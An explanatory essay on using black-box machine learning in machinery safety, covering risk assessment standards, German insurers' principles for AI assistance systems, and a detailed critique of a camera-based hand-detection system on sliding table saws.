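# Trusting black-box machine learning in machinery and workplace safety: testing, risk management and conventional safeguards

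## How machines are made safe and what a trained model changes

Machine safety is the branch of engineering that tries to stop saws, presses, robots and industrial trucks from injuring the people who work with them. For most of its history, it has used safeguards that are simple enough to check, such as a fence, a cover over a blade, or a switch that cuts the power when somebody opens a door. Manufacturers now also build machine learning into these machines, mostly to recognise people or hands in camera images, to steer vehicles and to adapt the movements of robots. Machine learning programs get their behaviour from examples instead of written rules. The most capable kind are deep neural networks, which engineers call black-box models because nobody can follow the path from input to output well enough to check it.

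Anyone who wants to put a black-box model into a machine has to argue indirectly that the machine is safe. The argument can draw on extensive testing, risk management over the machine's life, and conventional safeguards. Conventional safeguards work without machine learning and still protect people when the model is wrong. Engineers disagree about how far any of these measures justifies using the machine. Understanding their disagreement requires knowing how they make machines safe without machine learning.

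### The order of protective measures

A hazard is anything about a machine that can cause harm, such as a turning blade or a fast robot arm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The international standard ISO 12100 sets out how a designer assesses risks and reduces them to a tolerable level. In *Functional safety of machine controls*, Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) explain this procedure to practitioners. They work mainly at IFA, the research institute of the German Social Accident Insurance.

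The designer first defines the limits of the machine: the space it needs, how long it will last, what people will use it for and how they might foreseeably misuse it, including by defeating the safeguards. The designer then lists the hazards in every phase of the machine's life, paying particular attention to setting up, cleaning and clearing faults, when people reach in by hand. For each hazard, the designer estimates the severity of the injury, how often and how long people are exposed, how probable a hazardous event is, and whether a person could still get out of the way. These estimates assume that the machine has no protective measures yet, because they are used to determine which ones it needs.

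When a risk is too high, ISO 12100 prescribes an order of measures for reducing it. In a cell where a robot stacks heavy parts, the designer should first try to remove the hazard by design, for instance with a slower and weaker arm, or a conveyor that brings the parts out so that nobody has to go in. If a hazard remains, the designer adds safeguards, such as a fence around the cell and a door that stops the robot when opened. Warnings and instructions about the remaining risk come last because, unlike a weaker arm, they protect only people who read them and act on them. Hauke and colleagues accept such information as the main remedy only in exceptional cases, where technical protection would be economically unreasonable.

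For some machines, the first step, safe design, can remove only part of the danger. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a paper-cutting guillotine, in which a clamping bar presses down a stack of paper and a knife then cuts it. A knife that could not injure a hand would not cut the paper, and the operator has to reach near the blade to line up the stack. The designer can still cover every side except the operator's and add a mechanical link that makes the clamping bar shroud the knife whenever it is at rest. This prevents cuts from the stationary blade without any electronics. The moving knife needs safeguards. The operator must keep both hands on control buttons during the cut, and a light curtain, a row of light beams in front of the blade, detects a second person reaching in. A table saw poses much the same problem, since the operator's hand has to come near the blade to feed the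 wood.

### Safety functions and how reliable they must be

The light curtain on the guillotine is part of a safety function, which is a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. It must therefore meet a set reliability. Such a function runs from a sensor through some logic to an actuator, which cuts the power or applies the brake. The main standard for these control systems is ISO 13849-1. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an overview from the German Social Accident Insurance, designers must now specify for each safety function the event that triggers it, the reaction, the permitted response time, the behaviour on loss of power, the conditions for a restart, and the safe state the machine must reach.

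A safe state is a condition in which the machine cannot injure anyone. This is often standstill, but stopping a guillotine on someone's hand would leave the hand trapped, so springs drive the knife and the bar back up. The specification for the light curtain is roughly that when an object interrupts a beam, the machine must stop the cut at once and return the knife and bar to their starting positions. This leaves nothing to interpret, because light either reaches the receiver or does not.

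A safety function can fail. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines a dangerous failure as one that prevents the function from operating when required, or makes it less likely to operate. Suppose a single relay cuts the robot's power when the door opens. If its contacts weld together, the robot keeps moving when the door opens. A two-channel version uses two relays, and either can stop the robot alone. The second relay adds little protection if the first welds unnoticed, because the machine then runs on one channel until that one fails too. Two-channel designs therefore include fault detection. The control system tests the channels or compares them, and brings the machine to the safe state if it finds a fault.

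ISO 13849-1 sorts such designs into five Categories. In Category 3 the safety function still works after any single fault, and in Category 4 it also still works after an accumulation of undetected faults. The standard also rates the share of dangerous failures that the tests catch, counting 60 percent as low coverage and 99 percent as high. Designers must also guard against a single cause, such as overheating or contamination, disabling both channels together.

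How reliable the function has to be depends on the risk, which the standard assesses using a short decision tree with three questions: whether the injury would be irreversible, whether someone is in the danger zone often or for long (one test is more than once every 15 minutes), and whether the person could still get out of the way. For the guillotine the answers are yes, yes and no, which leads to PL e, the highest of five performance levels (PL a to e). Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, as tabulated in Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*. The electrical standards IEC 61508 and IEC 62061 use a parallel scale, the safety integrity level (SIL), and Hauke and colleagues show how the two scales correspond. The years in the third column are calculated from the hourly failure rates for a machine that runs day and night.

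| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to one failure | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 1 to 3 in 1 million | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

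SIL 4 exists for other industries, but machinery has no known use for it.

These numbers cover only random hardware faults, such as a relay wearing out or a transistor burning through. Engineers can put a rate on such faults because they occur steadily across thousands of devices, even though they are unpredictable in any one. A systematic failure is built in through the design, the specification or the program, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Duplicating the hardware does not prevent it, because two identical controllers running the same faulty program will go wrong at the same moment. This is one reason why the guillotine in the IFA handbook uses two dissimilar channels in its logic.

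For software, ISO 13849-1 sets rules for development instead of a failure rate. Programmers follow the V-model, in which they write a specification, derive a design from it, break the design into modules and code those. At each stage, reviewers or testers check the result against the earlier documents. More of these measures are mandatory at higher performance levels. A control system reaches PL d only if its hardware meets the required failure rate and its developers followed the software rules for that level. This process depends on people being able to write down what the software should do and check the program against that description. According to the overview of the 2023 edition, the software section has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

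### What a trained model is

Most of these models learn from labelled examples. To build a hand detector, developers collect many images, mark whether and where a hand appears in each one, and feed them to a neural network. The network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and it may have millions or even billions of them. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce a score that measures the network's errors on the examples. In the next stage, called inference, a camera on the machine supplies a new image, and the computer applies the formula to it and outputs "hand" or "no hand".

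Training rarely eliminates all errors. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that even when it does, the same result is not guaranteed on images from actual use. Statistical guarantees exist, but they depend on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

Developers can stop a model's learning before putting it into use, which gives a frozen model, or let it go on learning on the job. Steimers (2022), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides from IFA, explains that a continuously learning model can adapt to changed conditions, but it drifts away from its specification and never has a fixed version to validate. Steimers also points out that a frozen model stays fixed for testing but does not adapt when conditions change. For example, a frozen model might calculate how close an operator may safely stand to a machine. If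 someone later speeds the machine up, the sensor readings stay the same, so the model gives the same distance, which is now too short.

An engineer with access to a deep network's file can read every parameter, but cannot say what the parameters mean or which ones represent a glove. In this sense the network is a black box, though the term wrongly suggests that it is sealed. According to the National Academies, researchers can see that a network picks out informative features, but not how those features are defined or where they end, so nobody can inspect them for gaps and errors. Corrado Mattiuzzo observes in *Is product safety compatible with complex, artificial intelligence?*, an article from KAN, the German commission that looks after occupational safety in standardisation, that designers of such systems have been unable to explain satisfactorily, even after an accident, why the systems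 behaved as they did.

### Where the usual method breaks down

Replacing the light curtain with a trained model makes the safety function harder to specify. The light curtain triggers when an object interrupts the beam, and that description is complete. If a model must instead detect a hand near the blade, the specification has to define what counts as a hand. Hands can be bare or gloved, of any size or skin colour, missing fingers, half hidden under a board, blurred by movement, covered in sawdust or lit from behind, and no list of such cases is ever complete. Steimers and Schneider (2022) conclude in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* that for tasks and surroundings of this complexity the specification will inevitably be vague and incomplete. The training images take over its role because they are the only full statement of what the developers meant by a hand, so any case missing from the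 images is also missing from the specification.

A designer can sometimes avoid this difficulty by rewording the task. Steimers and Schneider give the example of a robot arm that must not grip a person. Recognising people in every posture and outfit is hard. If the requirement says instead that the gripper may close only on certain listed workpieces, the designer can describe each of these completely and the problem becomes fairly easy. The rewording is useful, but it controls only what the gripper closes on, and an arm carrying the right workpiece can still hit someone. It helps even less at a saw, because the workpiece and the hand reach the blade together.

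Program review also fails for a neural network. When conventional software does something odd, a programmer can step through it, find the line responsible and change it. A neural network's code is short and general, and everything the network has learned is in its parameters, so a reviewer could approve every line without finding out anything about how it detects hands.

Trained models are also harder to test than ordinary software. For ordinary software, testers try values on either side of each limit. If a robot must stop above a certain speed, they run it just below that speed and just above. This works because the software's behaviour changes at known points. An image consists of thousands or millions of pixel values, and there are no known points at which the model's behaviour changes. The National Academies add that in a space of so many dimensions every image lies far from every other,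 which makes it hard even to define what it would mean for a set of test images to cover the task. Existing models also have difficulty detecting inputs unlike their training data, so a developer cannot rely on the model to flag cases it was not prepared for.

The last difficulty is that a trained network's systematic failures look random to somebody watching the machine. A frozen network always gives the same output for exactly the same image. If it overlooks a grey glove on a grey table, it will overlook it every time that image recurs, which makes this a systematic failure by the definition above. But camera images never repeat exactly, and a slight change in light or angle can change the result. Nobody can say beforehand which change will do it, so the misses seem to occur by chance over the working day. Steimers and Schneider argue more generally that people often take these systems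 for non-deterministic, when they really seem unpredictable because nobody can fully describe the task and the surroundings.

A measured miss rate is not enough to assign a model a performance level, because the rate applies only to the mix of gloves, lighting and workpieces in the test. In another workshop it may be quite different. A relay's failure rate also varies with temperature and load, but its manufacturer can state the limits within which the figure holds. Adding a second channel with a copy of the same model and the same camera image would meet the numerical requirements for hardware faults, but if the model missed a grey glove, the copy would miss it too.

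### Eight sources of risk

If the old method does not cover these failures, the risk assessment has to look for them specifically. To help with this, Steimers and Schneider sorted the risks peculiar to AI into eight groups. They drew these from the research literature and compared them with existing work on quality assurance and certification. They then checked whether the list would have exposed the technical faults behind several fatal accidents, mostly involving automated cars. It missed hardware weaknesses behind some of the accidents, so they added a group for those. The examples below come from their paper and from Steimers's slides.

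| Source of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Face recognition performs worse for people of colour when the training data contain too few of them |
| Privacy | An attacker extracts personal data from the finished model |
| Degree of automation and control | A person who is supposed to approve the system's decisions reacts too slowly or misreads the situation |
| Complexity of task and surroundings | A model made to find people in social-media photos fails to recognise workers in protective equipment |
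| Transparency and explainability | Testers and certifiers cannot understand the behaviour they are meant to assess |
| Security | Stickers on a traffic sign make a model misread it |
| System hardware | Errors creep in when developers transfer a model from the training computers to a small controller with different memory and another programming language |
| Technological maturity | A new method has so few hours of use behind it that its weaknesses are still unknown |

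Steimers and Schneider class the first three as ethical matters and the other five as matters of reliability and robustness. In machinery, these groups overlap. A hand detector that works worse on dark skin is unfair, and as a safety function it fails more often for operators with dark skin. Steimers and Schneider acknowledge that measures for fairness also make a system more robust. They expect new accidents and new methods to add to the list.

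Engineers can also know the risks without knowing how to address them. DGUV's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, an undated page about IFA's work in this field, says it is largely uncertain how to achieve properties such as reliability, robustness and predictability in these systems. Standards committees have since started to provide guidance, notably in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety and AI, and the European Union's new Machinery Regulation directly addresses self-learning safety components.

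### Two professions with different habits

The central finding of a 2025 report by the National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, is that the machine-learning and safety-engineering communities have different methods, standards and cultures. These must be reconciled before machine learning can deliver the expected safety benefits. The report is about systems that can kill when they fail and draws mostly on cars, aircraft and medicine. It covers factory machinery only marginally, but the finding applies there too.

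Safety engineers start from a defined setting and try to list every harm that could occur in it. Machine-learning researchers prefer general solutions that work across many settings. They often train on data collected for another purpose, and they define the setting only implicitly, as whatever the data contain. According to the report, these researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining all the risks, and developers have already deployed systems in public without ensuring their safety. The two groups hardly talk to each other. Safety engineers are sceptical of machine-learning models, and some of their standards forbid certain uses of them.

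On ImageNet, a well-known test in which models sort photographs by the object they show, an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent, while the most critical conventional systems aim for failure rates below one in a billion. The National Academies, whose report makes this comparison, consider it essentially impossible to close this gap through statistical learning alone. They want designers to build systems that allow for a good deal of uncertainty in sensor readings.

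The comparison is somewhat rough, because the first figure is errors per photograph, while safety standards limit dangerous failures per hour. Machinery also has less demanding targets than aircraft flight controls. Still, a made-up example suggests that a gap remains in a fairer calculation. Suppose a detector misses one hand in a thousand, which is fifty times better than the ImageNet figure, and a hand enters the danger zone once an hour. The result is one dangerous failure per thousand hours, a thousand times the upper limit for PL d.

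In that situation, according to Mattiuzzo's KAN article, developers resort to a kind of argument used in nuclear power and aerospace, which offers strong circumstantial evidence instead of proof. Safety then depends mainly on how people specified, tested and monitored the system, and less on properties of the product that an inspector could verify. Mattiuzzo objects that someone would first have to show that the criteria for such arguments are complete and reliable.

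There are four main views on what should follow from this. The first is that conventional protection comes first, so a trained model may assist the operator, for example in a camera system that watches for hands at a table saw, but may not replace a guard or count as a safety function. The second is that thorough testing under specified operating conditions, combined with risk management over the machine's whole life, can justify relying on a black box. The third is that the model may run the machine as long as the safety claim rests on a conventional safeguard that protects people whatever the model does. The fourth is that a model may perform a safety function only if people can explain its decisions or prove mathematically that it stays within set limits.

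## The view that conventional protection comes first and AI may only assist

Germany's statutory accident insurers hold that conventional protection comes first. They pay for treatment and compensation when employees get hurt at work, and they run DGUV Test, a group of bodies that test and certify machines. DGUV Test's *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) sets out their position in ten principles. The five-page guide is for testers who have to write requirements for particular products, and it does not cover ethics or liability.

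### The ten principles

The first principle is that when conventional technology can do a task, designers should prefer it to AI. DGUV Test reasons that machines with safety functions are often very dangerous, and that designers control the danger with two-channel systems. Testers can check these systems because ISO 13849-1 and related standards set out what to look for. In 2021 none of these standards had specific requirements for AI, and testers needed a way to verify black boxes such as deep neural networks. If a designer chose AI without needing it, testers would lose the ability to check the safeguard.

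DGUV Test bases this preference on the current state of the art and expects to adapt or even abandon it as the technology advances. The preference also applies only where conventional technology can do the task, and people can disagree about what the task is, as with the table saw described below.

The second principle concerns assistance systems, which support the operator. They range from motorised lifting aids to systems that monitor the work alongside the operator and react to what they detect. If such a system uses AI, testers must not rate it as a safety function, because assistance systems do not usually meet the requirements of ISO 13849-1 for protecting people. A designer who counted one as a safety function would be including unproven protection in the risk assessment. The operator must also be able to take full control of the process at any time.

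According to the eighth principle, an AI system must not appear safer than it is. An operator who believes that a saw detects every hand has less reason to keep their hands away from the blade. DGUV Test therefore wants manufacturers to describe the system's functions and limits unambiguously, to show the operator whether it is working, and where possible to indicate when the operator is approaching a limit. With a black-box model, a manufacturer can state the hand speed or lighting for which the system is meant to work, but cannot list the cases in which the model will fail to detect a hand.

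DGUV Test bases the tenth principle on the same difficulty. Manufacturers must monitor the product in use, because no specification of such a system is complete and its surroundings may change later. They must collect information from its use and about similar products on the market, and check whether new risks have appeared or old ones have become unacceptable.

The other six principles mostly deal with machines in which AI is part of the control system. Models that keep learning during use must not have a dangerous effect on safety functions, since somebody would have to keep re-verifying them. The decision-maker, DGUV Test's term for whatever decides on the machine's safe behaviour, must itself be safe. It should preferably be a control system rather than a person, and it must keep the AI-controlled machine in an acceptable state, if necessary by restricting its operation or shutting it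 down. Designers must build it to a functional safety standard and allow for systematic failures as well as worn-out components.

The decision-maker also needs reliable data. This requires redundant sensors and plausibility checks during operation, and varied examples during training, so that a system for identifying people is trained on different heights, builds, skin colours and faces. Manufacturers must store the data behind each decision with a timestamp so that others can trace the decision afterwards. The safety-related parts of the control system take priority over the rest, including any AI, and neither the AI nor an intruder may be able to alter them.

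Under these principles, DGUV Test still allows the decision-maker to use AI for safety decisions if it meets certain conditions, for example on data quality, hardware and software. But in 2021 this permission had little practical value, because the decision-maker also had to comply with a functional safety standard, and those standards contained nothing specific to AI.

### Where assistance ends and a safety function begins

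Distinguishing assistance functions from safety functions requires a workable test, and the insurers provide one in DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems on machinery* (2026), known as GS-BAU-70. GS-BAU-70 applies to assistance systems with or without AI and sorts them into five classes.

| Class | What the system does | Examples | Part of the required risk reduction? |
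|---|---|---|---|
| A | Informs the user | Camera image as a visual aid | No |
| B | Warns the user | Alarm on recognising a person | No |
| C | Intervenes, but the user can override it | Braking for a person; hand detection on saws | No |
| D | Intervenes, but the user can override it; may take over part of the task | Automated driving and loading functions; class C examples when they are part of the risk reduction | Yes |
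| E | Runs fully automatically without the possibility of an override | Driverless driving and loading | Outside GS-BAU-70 |

The same device, running the same model, can belong to class C or class D, depending on whether the designer relies on it in the risk assessment. Suppose a wheel loader has a camera that applies the brakes when it recognises a person behind the vehicle. If the risk assessment shows that mirrors and separate walkways make the loader acceptably safe without the camera, the camera is in class C. If the designer needs the camera to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, it is in class D and must meet all the requirements of ISO 13849-1.

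Class C systems still have to pass tests. DGUV Test requires testers to examine their reliability, for instance through endurance tests and detection rates, but leaves the criteria and the number of repetitions to the testing body. A system must detect and signal its own failures if the user would not otherwise notice them. It does not have to reach any performance level, but its self-checks must take functional safety requirements into account. The user remains fully responsible.

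DGUV Test asks that the system be reliable within the limits that users can reasonably expect. This is an odd standard for AI, because its public image may influence what operators expect of it, as Beckers (2025) warns in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, an article in the insurers' magazine DGUV Forum. He concludes that manufacturers need to communicate the system's limits clearly.

### Whether the position still holds

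The insurers have kept to their position. Beckers writes that classical methods cannot rigorously prove that an AI system is safe, partly because nobody can test every situation in which it will have to work. He recommends assistance functions as a way to benefit from AI in the meantime. These functions need no such proof because they do not formally contribute to the required risk reduction, but manufacturers may use them only alongside existing safeguards.

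A year later, Svenja Granderath of BGHM, the accident insurer for the wood and metal trades, also concludes in DGUV Forum's *Digitalisierung und KI im Arbeitsschutz* (2026) that, for now, AI can support safety functions but not replace them. She writes that AI can also deal with hazards that conventional safety functions have not covered, such as people behaving in unforeseen ways. It could, for example, stop a machine when somebody bypasses a guard. She adds that nobody can show by calculation how much such systems reduce the risk. The current edition of GS-BAU-70, which came into force in February 2026, uses the same classes as DGUV Test's *Grundsätze für die Prüfung und Zertifizierung von sicherheitsrelevanten Assistenzsystemen an Maschinen* (2022).

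Granderath and Beckers give somewhat different reasons. In the DGUV Forum article, Granderath contrasts safety functions, which must be deterministic, with AI systems, which she describes as probabilistic. Beckers calls AI systems deterministic at their core, which describes a frozen model more accurately. It also identifies the difficulty better, because a frozen model would meet a requirement for determinism and still be impossible to check in the usual way.

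Granderath and Beckers both treat the position as provisional. Granderath attributes it mainly to gaps in standards and regulation, which committees are working to fill. Beckers expects that further research and clearer rules will make a proof more likely. Neither gives a date or says what evidence would be enough.

### A saw that looks for hands

The best-documented application of this view is a sliding table saw made by the German company Altendorf. The operator lays a board on the sliding table and guides it past the blade by hand. Standards require a guard over the blade. According to DGUV's information sheet on equipping these saws, *Tisch- und Formatkreissägemaschinen* (2019), the guard keeps hands off the running blade, stops flying chips and connects to the dust extraction. The operator must lower the guard to the height of the board and may not work without it.

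Many operators still work without the guard. DGUV reports on 99 accidents that BGHM investigated between 2013 and 2018. In 59 percent of them, nobody had fitted the upper guard. Of all the accidents, 78 percent happened during the cut, and many of the others happened when someone reached for an offcut or a finished piece while the blade was still running. These figures do not include how often people work without the guard and have no accident, so they cannot be used to calculate how much its absence raises the risk.

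The injuries are often serious, and 47 percent of the reportable accidents leave permanent damage. In Germany, an accident is reportable if it keeps an employee off work for more than three days. The total number is unclear. IFA (2024), an information sheet on the Altendorf saw, gives 177 accidents between 2014 and 2017. This is probably a sample, because DGUV's earlier sheet gives the same number for a set of accidents from 2014 to 2016 that BGHM evaluated. The trade magazine Furniture Production gives 1,554 accidents on sliding table saws for 2019 alone. Altendorf, citing DGUV figures for 2022, reports nine reportable accidents per working day on table saws of both kinds, or well over 2,000 a year.

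Altendorf's Hand Guard system is meant to keep hands away from the saw blade even when the guard is missing or badly set. IWF (2022), the organiser of a woodworking trade fair in Atlanta, describes two overhead cameras that continuously follow the operator's hands, which a trained model recognises. If a hand moves towards the blade or comes too close to it, a servo motor pulls the blade below the table. *Sicherheitsvorrichtungen an Formatkreissägen* (2023), from the construction industry's accident insurer BG BAU, gives the monitored area as 1,558 by 1,262 millimetres. The retraction damages neither the saw nor the board, and the operator can resume work within 20 seconds.

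Before each start, the system tests whether it can find both of the operator's hands in the image, and the blade will not turn unless it does. IFA explains that this only establishes whether the system can recognise these hands on that day. The model is frozen, so it does not learn from the test. The cameras can also recognise more than two hands, which protects a second person at the saw, but that person should first check manually that the system detects them.

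The start-up test is a clever way to deal with a model whose blind spots are unknown. If the system cannot recognise a certain glove, or dirt has covered a lens, the operator finds out before the blade starts. But the test covers only the conditions at that moment. Later, a board may half hide the same hand or a sudden slip may blur it, and an accident is more likely to involve a hand in that state than one held out for inspection.

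The system also has to be quick. BG BAU gives 50 to 210 milliseconds for lowering the blade and 2 metres per second as the highest hand speed for which the system is suitable. The distance a hand covers in that time is its speed multiplied by the time:

- 2 m/s × 0.050 s = 0.10 m
- 2 m/s × 0.210 s = 0.42 m

The system therefore has to react while a fast hand is still 10 to 42 centimetres from the blade. If the lowering time does not include the time the cameras and model take to recognise the hand, the distance has to be greater. If the blade stands in the middle of the monitored area, the nearest edge is about 63 centimetres away. When a hand enters there at full speed and the blade takes the longest time to lower, the system has 21 centimetres, or about a tenth of a second, to recognise the hand. A hand that slips from 15 centimetres away reaches the blade in 75 milliseconds, so whether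 the blade drops in time depends on whether its lowering time is near the short or the long end of the range. BG BAU does not say what determines the lowering time, though the height of the blade above the table presumably matters.

### What the testers examined

BGHM asked IFA in 2019 to evaluate the concept, and together they wrote the requirements for it. By May 2022 IFA had checked both the specification and the finished system against those requirements. It concentrated on whether skin colour, dirt on the skin, tattoos, lighting and hand position might affect recognition. The system passed, and BGHM then certified the saw as a whole. Altendorf has sold the saw since May 2022, and the system is available only with this model.

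The list of factors is sensible, since it covers differences between workers that a poor set of training images would leave out. But IFA does not state how many hands it tested, how many trials it ran or how many hands the system missed. Altendorf (2022), in its announcement of the certification, reports thousands of material, design and functional tests but not how many of them concerned hand detection. That number matters because it takes about 3,000 independent trials without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that a system misses fewer than one hand in a thousand. The publication list in IFA's *Intelligent technical systems and the working environment* includes a 2024 conference paper on an assistance system for sliding table saws, which would be the natural place to look for such figures.

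BG BAU also writes that a field trial of 50 machines running for 15 months proved the system's effectiveness and reliability. That is 62.5 machine-years, a respectable test of whether the cameras and the lowering mechanism survive in a workshop, but much weaker evidence about how often the system misses a hand. A saw can run for years without an accident, so a trial of this size could end without an injury even if the system missed a fair share of hands. BG BAU doesn't report how often a hand came dangerously close or how often the blade failed to drop, and both figures are needed to judge the system's effectiveness.

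According to Altendorf, certification required the system to work at hand speeds of up to 2 metres per second, reach performance level c (PL c), and detect hands with "appropriate" reliability. The performance level applies only to the control system and does not measure how well the saw protects the operator's hands. Dangerous failures are so rare at PL c that the blade will almost certainly drop once the model has detected a hand.

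The performance level does not depend on whether the model reports the hand. If the model overlooked one hand in ten, the control system would not receive the signal to lower the blade in those cases, and the blade would keep turning even though the control system was working as designed. The performance level would still be c, even if the model overlooked every second hand. Protection depends on both parts, but the only published requirement for the part that uses AI is the word "appropriate". Altendorf says that this condition was based on criteria for autonomous and AI systems, but gives no figure.

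IFA acknowledged this gap, and the gap is why the system counts as assistance. To classify it as a protective device, the testers would have needed proof that it recognises all hands in every work situation, and IFA considers such proof impossible for a system based on machine learning. The German version, IFA's *KI-basiertes Assistenzsystem für Formatkreissägen* (2023), uses the word "naturgemäß", meaning the impossibility lies in the nature of the technology. That goes further than Beckers and Granderath, who expect the obstacles to shrink. If IFA is right, better standards will not help unless they also change what counts as proof.

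PL c tolerates some failures, but only random hardware faults. Designers must still specify what a device detects and show that it does so, as they can for a light curtain. IFA was applying this ordinary rule to the saw when it asked for detection of every hand in every situation. The rule does not allow for a model that misses hands, even at a low, measured rate.

### The comparison with a capacitive system

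A saw can also detect a hand without image recognition. One older type stops the blade abruptly when it touches human tissue. Thomas Weiler of TU Wien, quoted in stol.it's *Kreissäge versteckt sich vor nahendem Finger*, considers that really too late, and the sudden stop can damage the blade. His group thought of using the blade itself as a sensor, somewhat like an antenna. The Austrian manufacturer Felder sells a system that works this way. According to BG BAU, the system measures how an approaching hand changes the electrical capacitance around the blade, and drops the blade within a few milliseconds. It reacts only when the hand is a few millimetres away. Conductive materials such as metal can trigger it by mistake, so the operator can switch it off with a key when cutting them.

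The Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation (IPA) compared a capacitive system with the camera system, and Altendorf reported the results in a press release, *Fraunhofer IPA study on two current safety assistance systems* (2023). The researchers moved test pieces towards the blade at speeds from 0.2 metres per second, a slow working speed, to 2 metres per second, typical of a slip. Both systems reliably detected the test pieces and lowered the blade, but only the camera system prevented damage to the pieces in all the tests.

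This result is physically plausible. If the capacitive system reacts when a hand is 5 millimetres from the blade, a hand moving at 0.2 metres per second takes 25 milliseconds to reach it, which is enough time for a blade that drops in a few milliseconds. At 2 metres per second, the hand takes only 2.5 milliseconds and may arrive before the blade has dropped.

The comparison provides less evidence about the AI. It shows that the camera system has more time to react because it watches a larger area, but not whether the model would also recognise a dirty glove behind a board. The Fraunhofer researcher whom Altendorf quotes limits the finding to the selected test conditions. Altendorf does not say who commissioned the study, how many runs there were or how badly the capacitive system's test pieces were damaged. A scratched test piece and a severed one would both count as damaged. Altendorf's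 conclusion that capacitive systems protect against serious injuries only at slow speeds goes beyond the quoted result.

The two systems also show that the insurers' first principle depends heavily on how the task is described. If the task is to lower the blade when a hand is about to touch it, a capacitive sensor can do it, and a designer should prefer the sensor to AI. If the task is to prevent any contact when a hand moves at the speed of a slip, the Fraunhofer result suggests that only the camera system can do it, so the principle no longer rules out AI. BG BAU has not chosen between them and subsidises saws with either system.

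### Whether the system can only add protection

The main advantage of the insurers' approach is that it requires the guard to stay. IFA insists on this partly because the guard also protects against hazards the cameras don't address, such as flying chips. If the model misses a hand, the operator is no worse off than on an ordinary saw, and if it detects one, it may save a finger. Nobody needs to know the miss rate, or prove what a black box will do, to see that this is an improvement.

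This view assumes that the guard is in place. The BGHM investigations suggest that it is missing at many of the saws where people get hurt, and there the camera system would be the only thing between the hand and the blade. That is a good reason to install the system, but it also means that when the system is needed most, it would be doing the job of a safety function without having met the requirements for one.

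DGUV Test requires manufacturers to describe any new hazards that come directly from an assistance system, and to design the system so that it does not encourage risky behaviour. The second requirement is harder to meet, because operators who trust the cameras may leave the guard off more often. They would then lose some of the guard's protection, even though the cameras add protection to the machine.

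Hazards for which no conventional safeguard exists pose another difficulty. Granderath values AI partly because it can deal with them, but GS-BAU-70 allows a system in class C only if the machine is acceptably safe without it. Otherwise the designer has to put the system in class D and provide the required proof, which the insurers consider out of reach at present. A designer could therefore be tempted to judge the remaining risk acceptable to keep the system in the easier class. Considerable risk can pass as acceptable, as with the saw, whose standard guard satisfies the rules even though Germany records nine accidents per working day.

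### Selling assistance for its protective effect

Critics can object that the word "assistance" lets a manufacturer sell a product for its protective effect without the proof that a safety function needs. They can point to Altendorf's advertising. In 2022 Altendorf announced that the system could almost completely prevent up to 120 reportable accidents a month, and compared a saw without it to a car without airbags. In its undated article *Accidents at work involving sliding table saws*, the company argues that the system's safety mark makes it a recognised "effective technical protective measure" and that buying it reduces an employer's liability risks. A buyer who reads this would be unlikely to realise that IFA had expressly declined to classify the system as a protective device.

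The company has since become more careful in places. Altendorf's *HAND GUARD* (2026) says the system "helps prevent" accidents and now compares it to collision warnings in cars, which support a driver who remains responsible. This is closer to what class C means. It also says that operators of saws delivered since August 2025 can temporarily disable the system for certain applications, whereas BG BAU had praised it in 2023 because nobody could switch it off. DGUV Test permits switching the system off where this avoids particular problems, provided that a signal shows throughout that it is off.

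The insurers have contributed to the confusion. BG BAU lists the saw among safety devices and writes that its reliability is proven and that it can prevent even the smallest injuries. This language is hard to reconcile with the insurers' own principle that AI must not create a false impression of safety. The subsidy is easier to defend, because an insurer that pays for amputated fingers can reasonably support a device that will probably prevent some amputations, even if it cannot show how many.

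The insurers answer the objection by saying that the missing proof does no harm as long as nobody relies on the AI for protection. Beckers says that assistance systems offer a way to use AI without a rigorous safety proof. They still have to meet quality requirements, and the existing safeguards remain compulsory. Waiting for a proof that may never come would also leave operators of ordinary saws without this assistance. IFA adds that selling the system together with the guard makes it possible to gather practical experience.

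This answer is convincing as a defence of the decision to allow the saw onto the market, but less convincing as a defence of how Altendorf and BG BAU describe it, because their descriptions encourage people to rely on it in a way the insurers say nobody should. Figures from practical use on how many people have injured themselves on saws with the system, and how often the blade failed to drop, could settle part of the dispute. IFA reported no such figures in 2024, and neither did Altendorf in 2026, four years after the first deliveries. The insurers' tenth principle requires manufacturers to collect this information but does not require them to publish it.

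## The view that testing and risk management can justify a black box

IFA declined to classify the saw's hand detection as a protective device because nobody could prove that it recognises every hand in every situation. Supporters of a performance-based approach think such proof should not be required. Nobody can trace how a forklift driver's brain decides to brake for a colleague, either. Employers let drivers work because the drivers have passed a test and have a good record. Employers also put up mirrors and mark walkways because even good drivers sometimes fail to look. On this view, a manufacturer may similarly rely on a black-box model if it tests the model thoroughly under specified operating conditions and manages the remaining risk for as long as the machine is in use.

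### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London defended this approach for AI in medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that the evidence that a treatment works can be much firmer than the theory of why it works. Acting on the theory can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes as much breast tissue as possible, because their theory of the disease implied the cancer would then be less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

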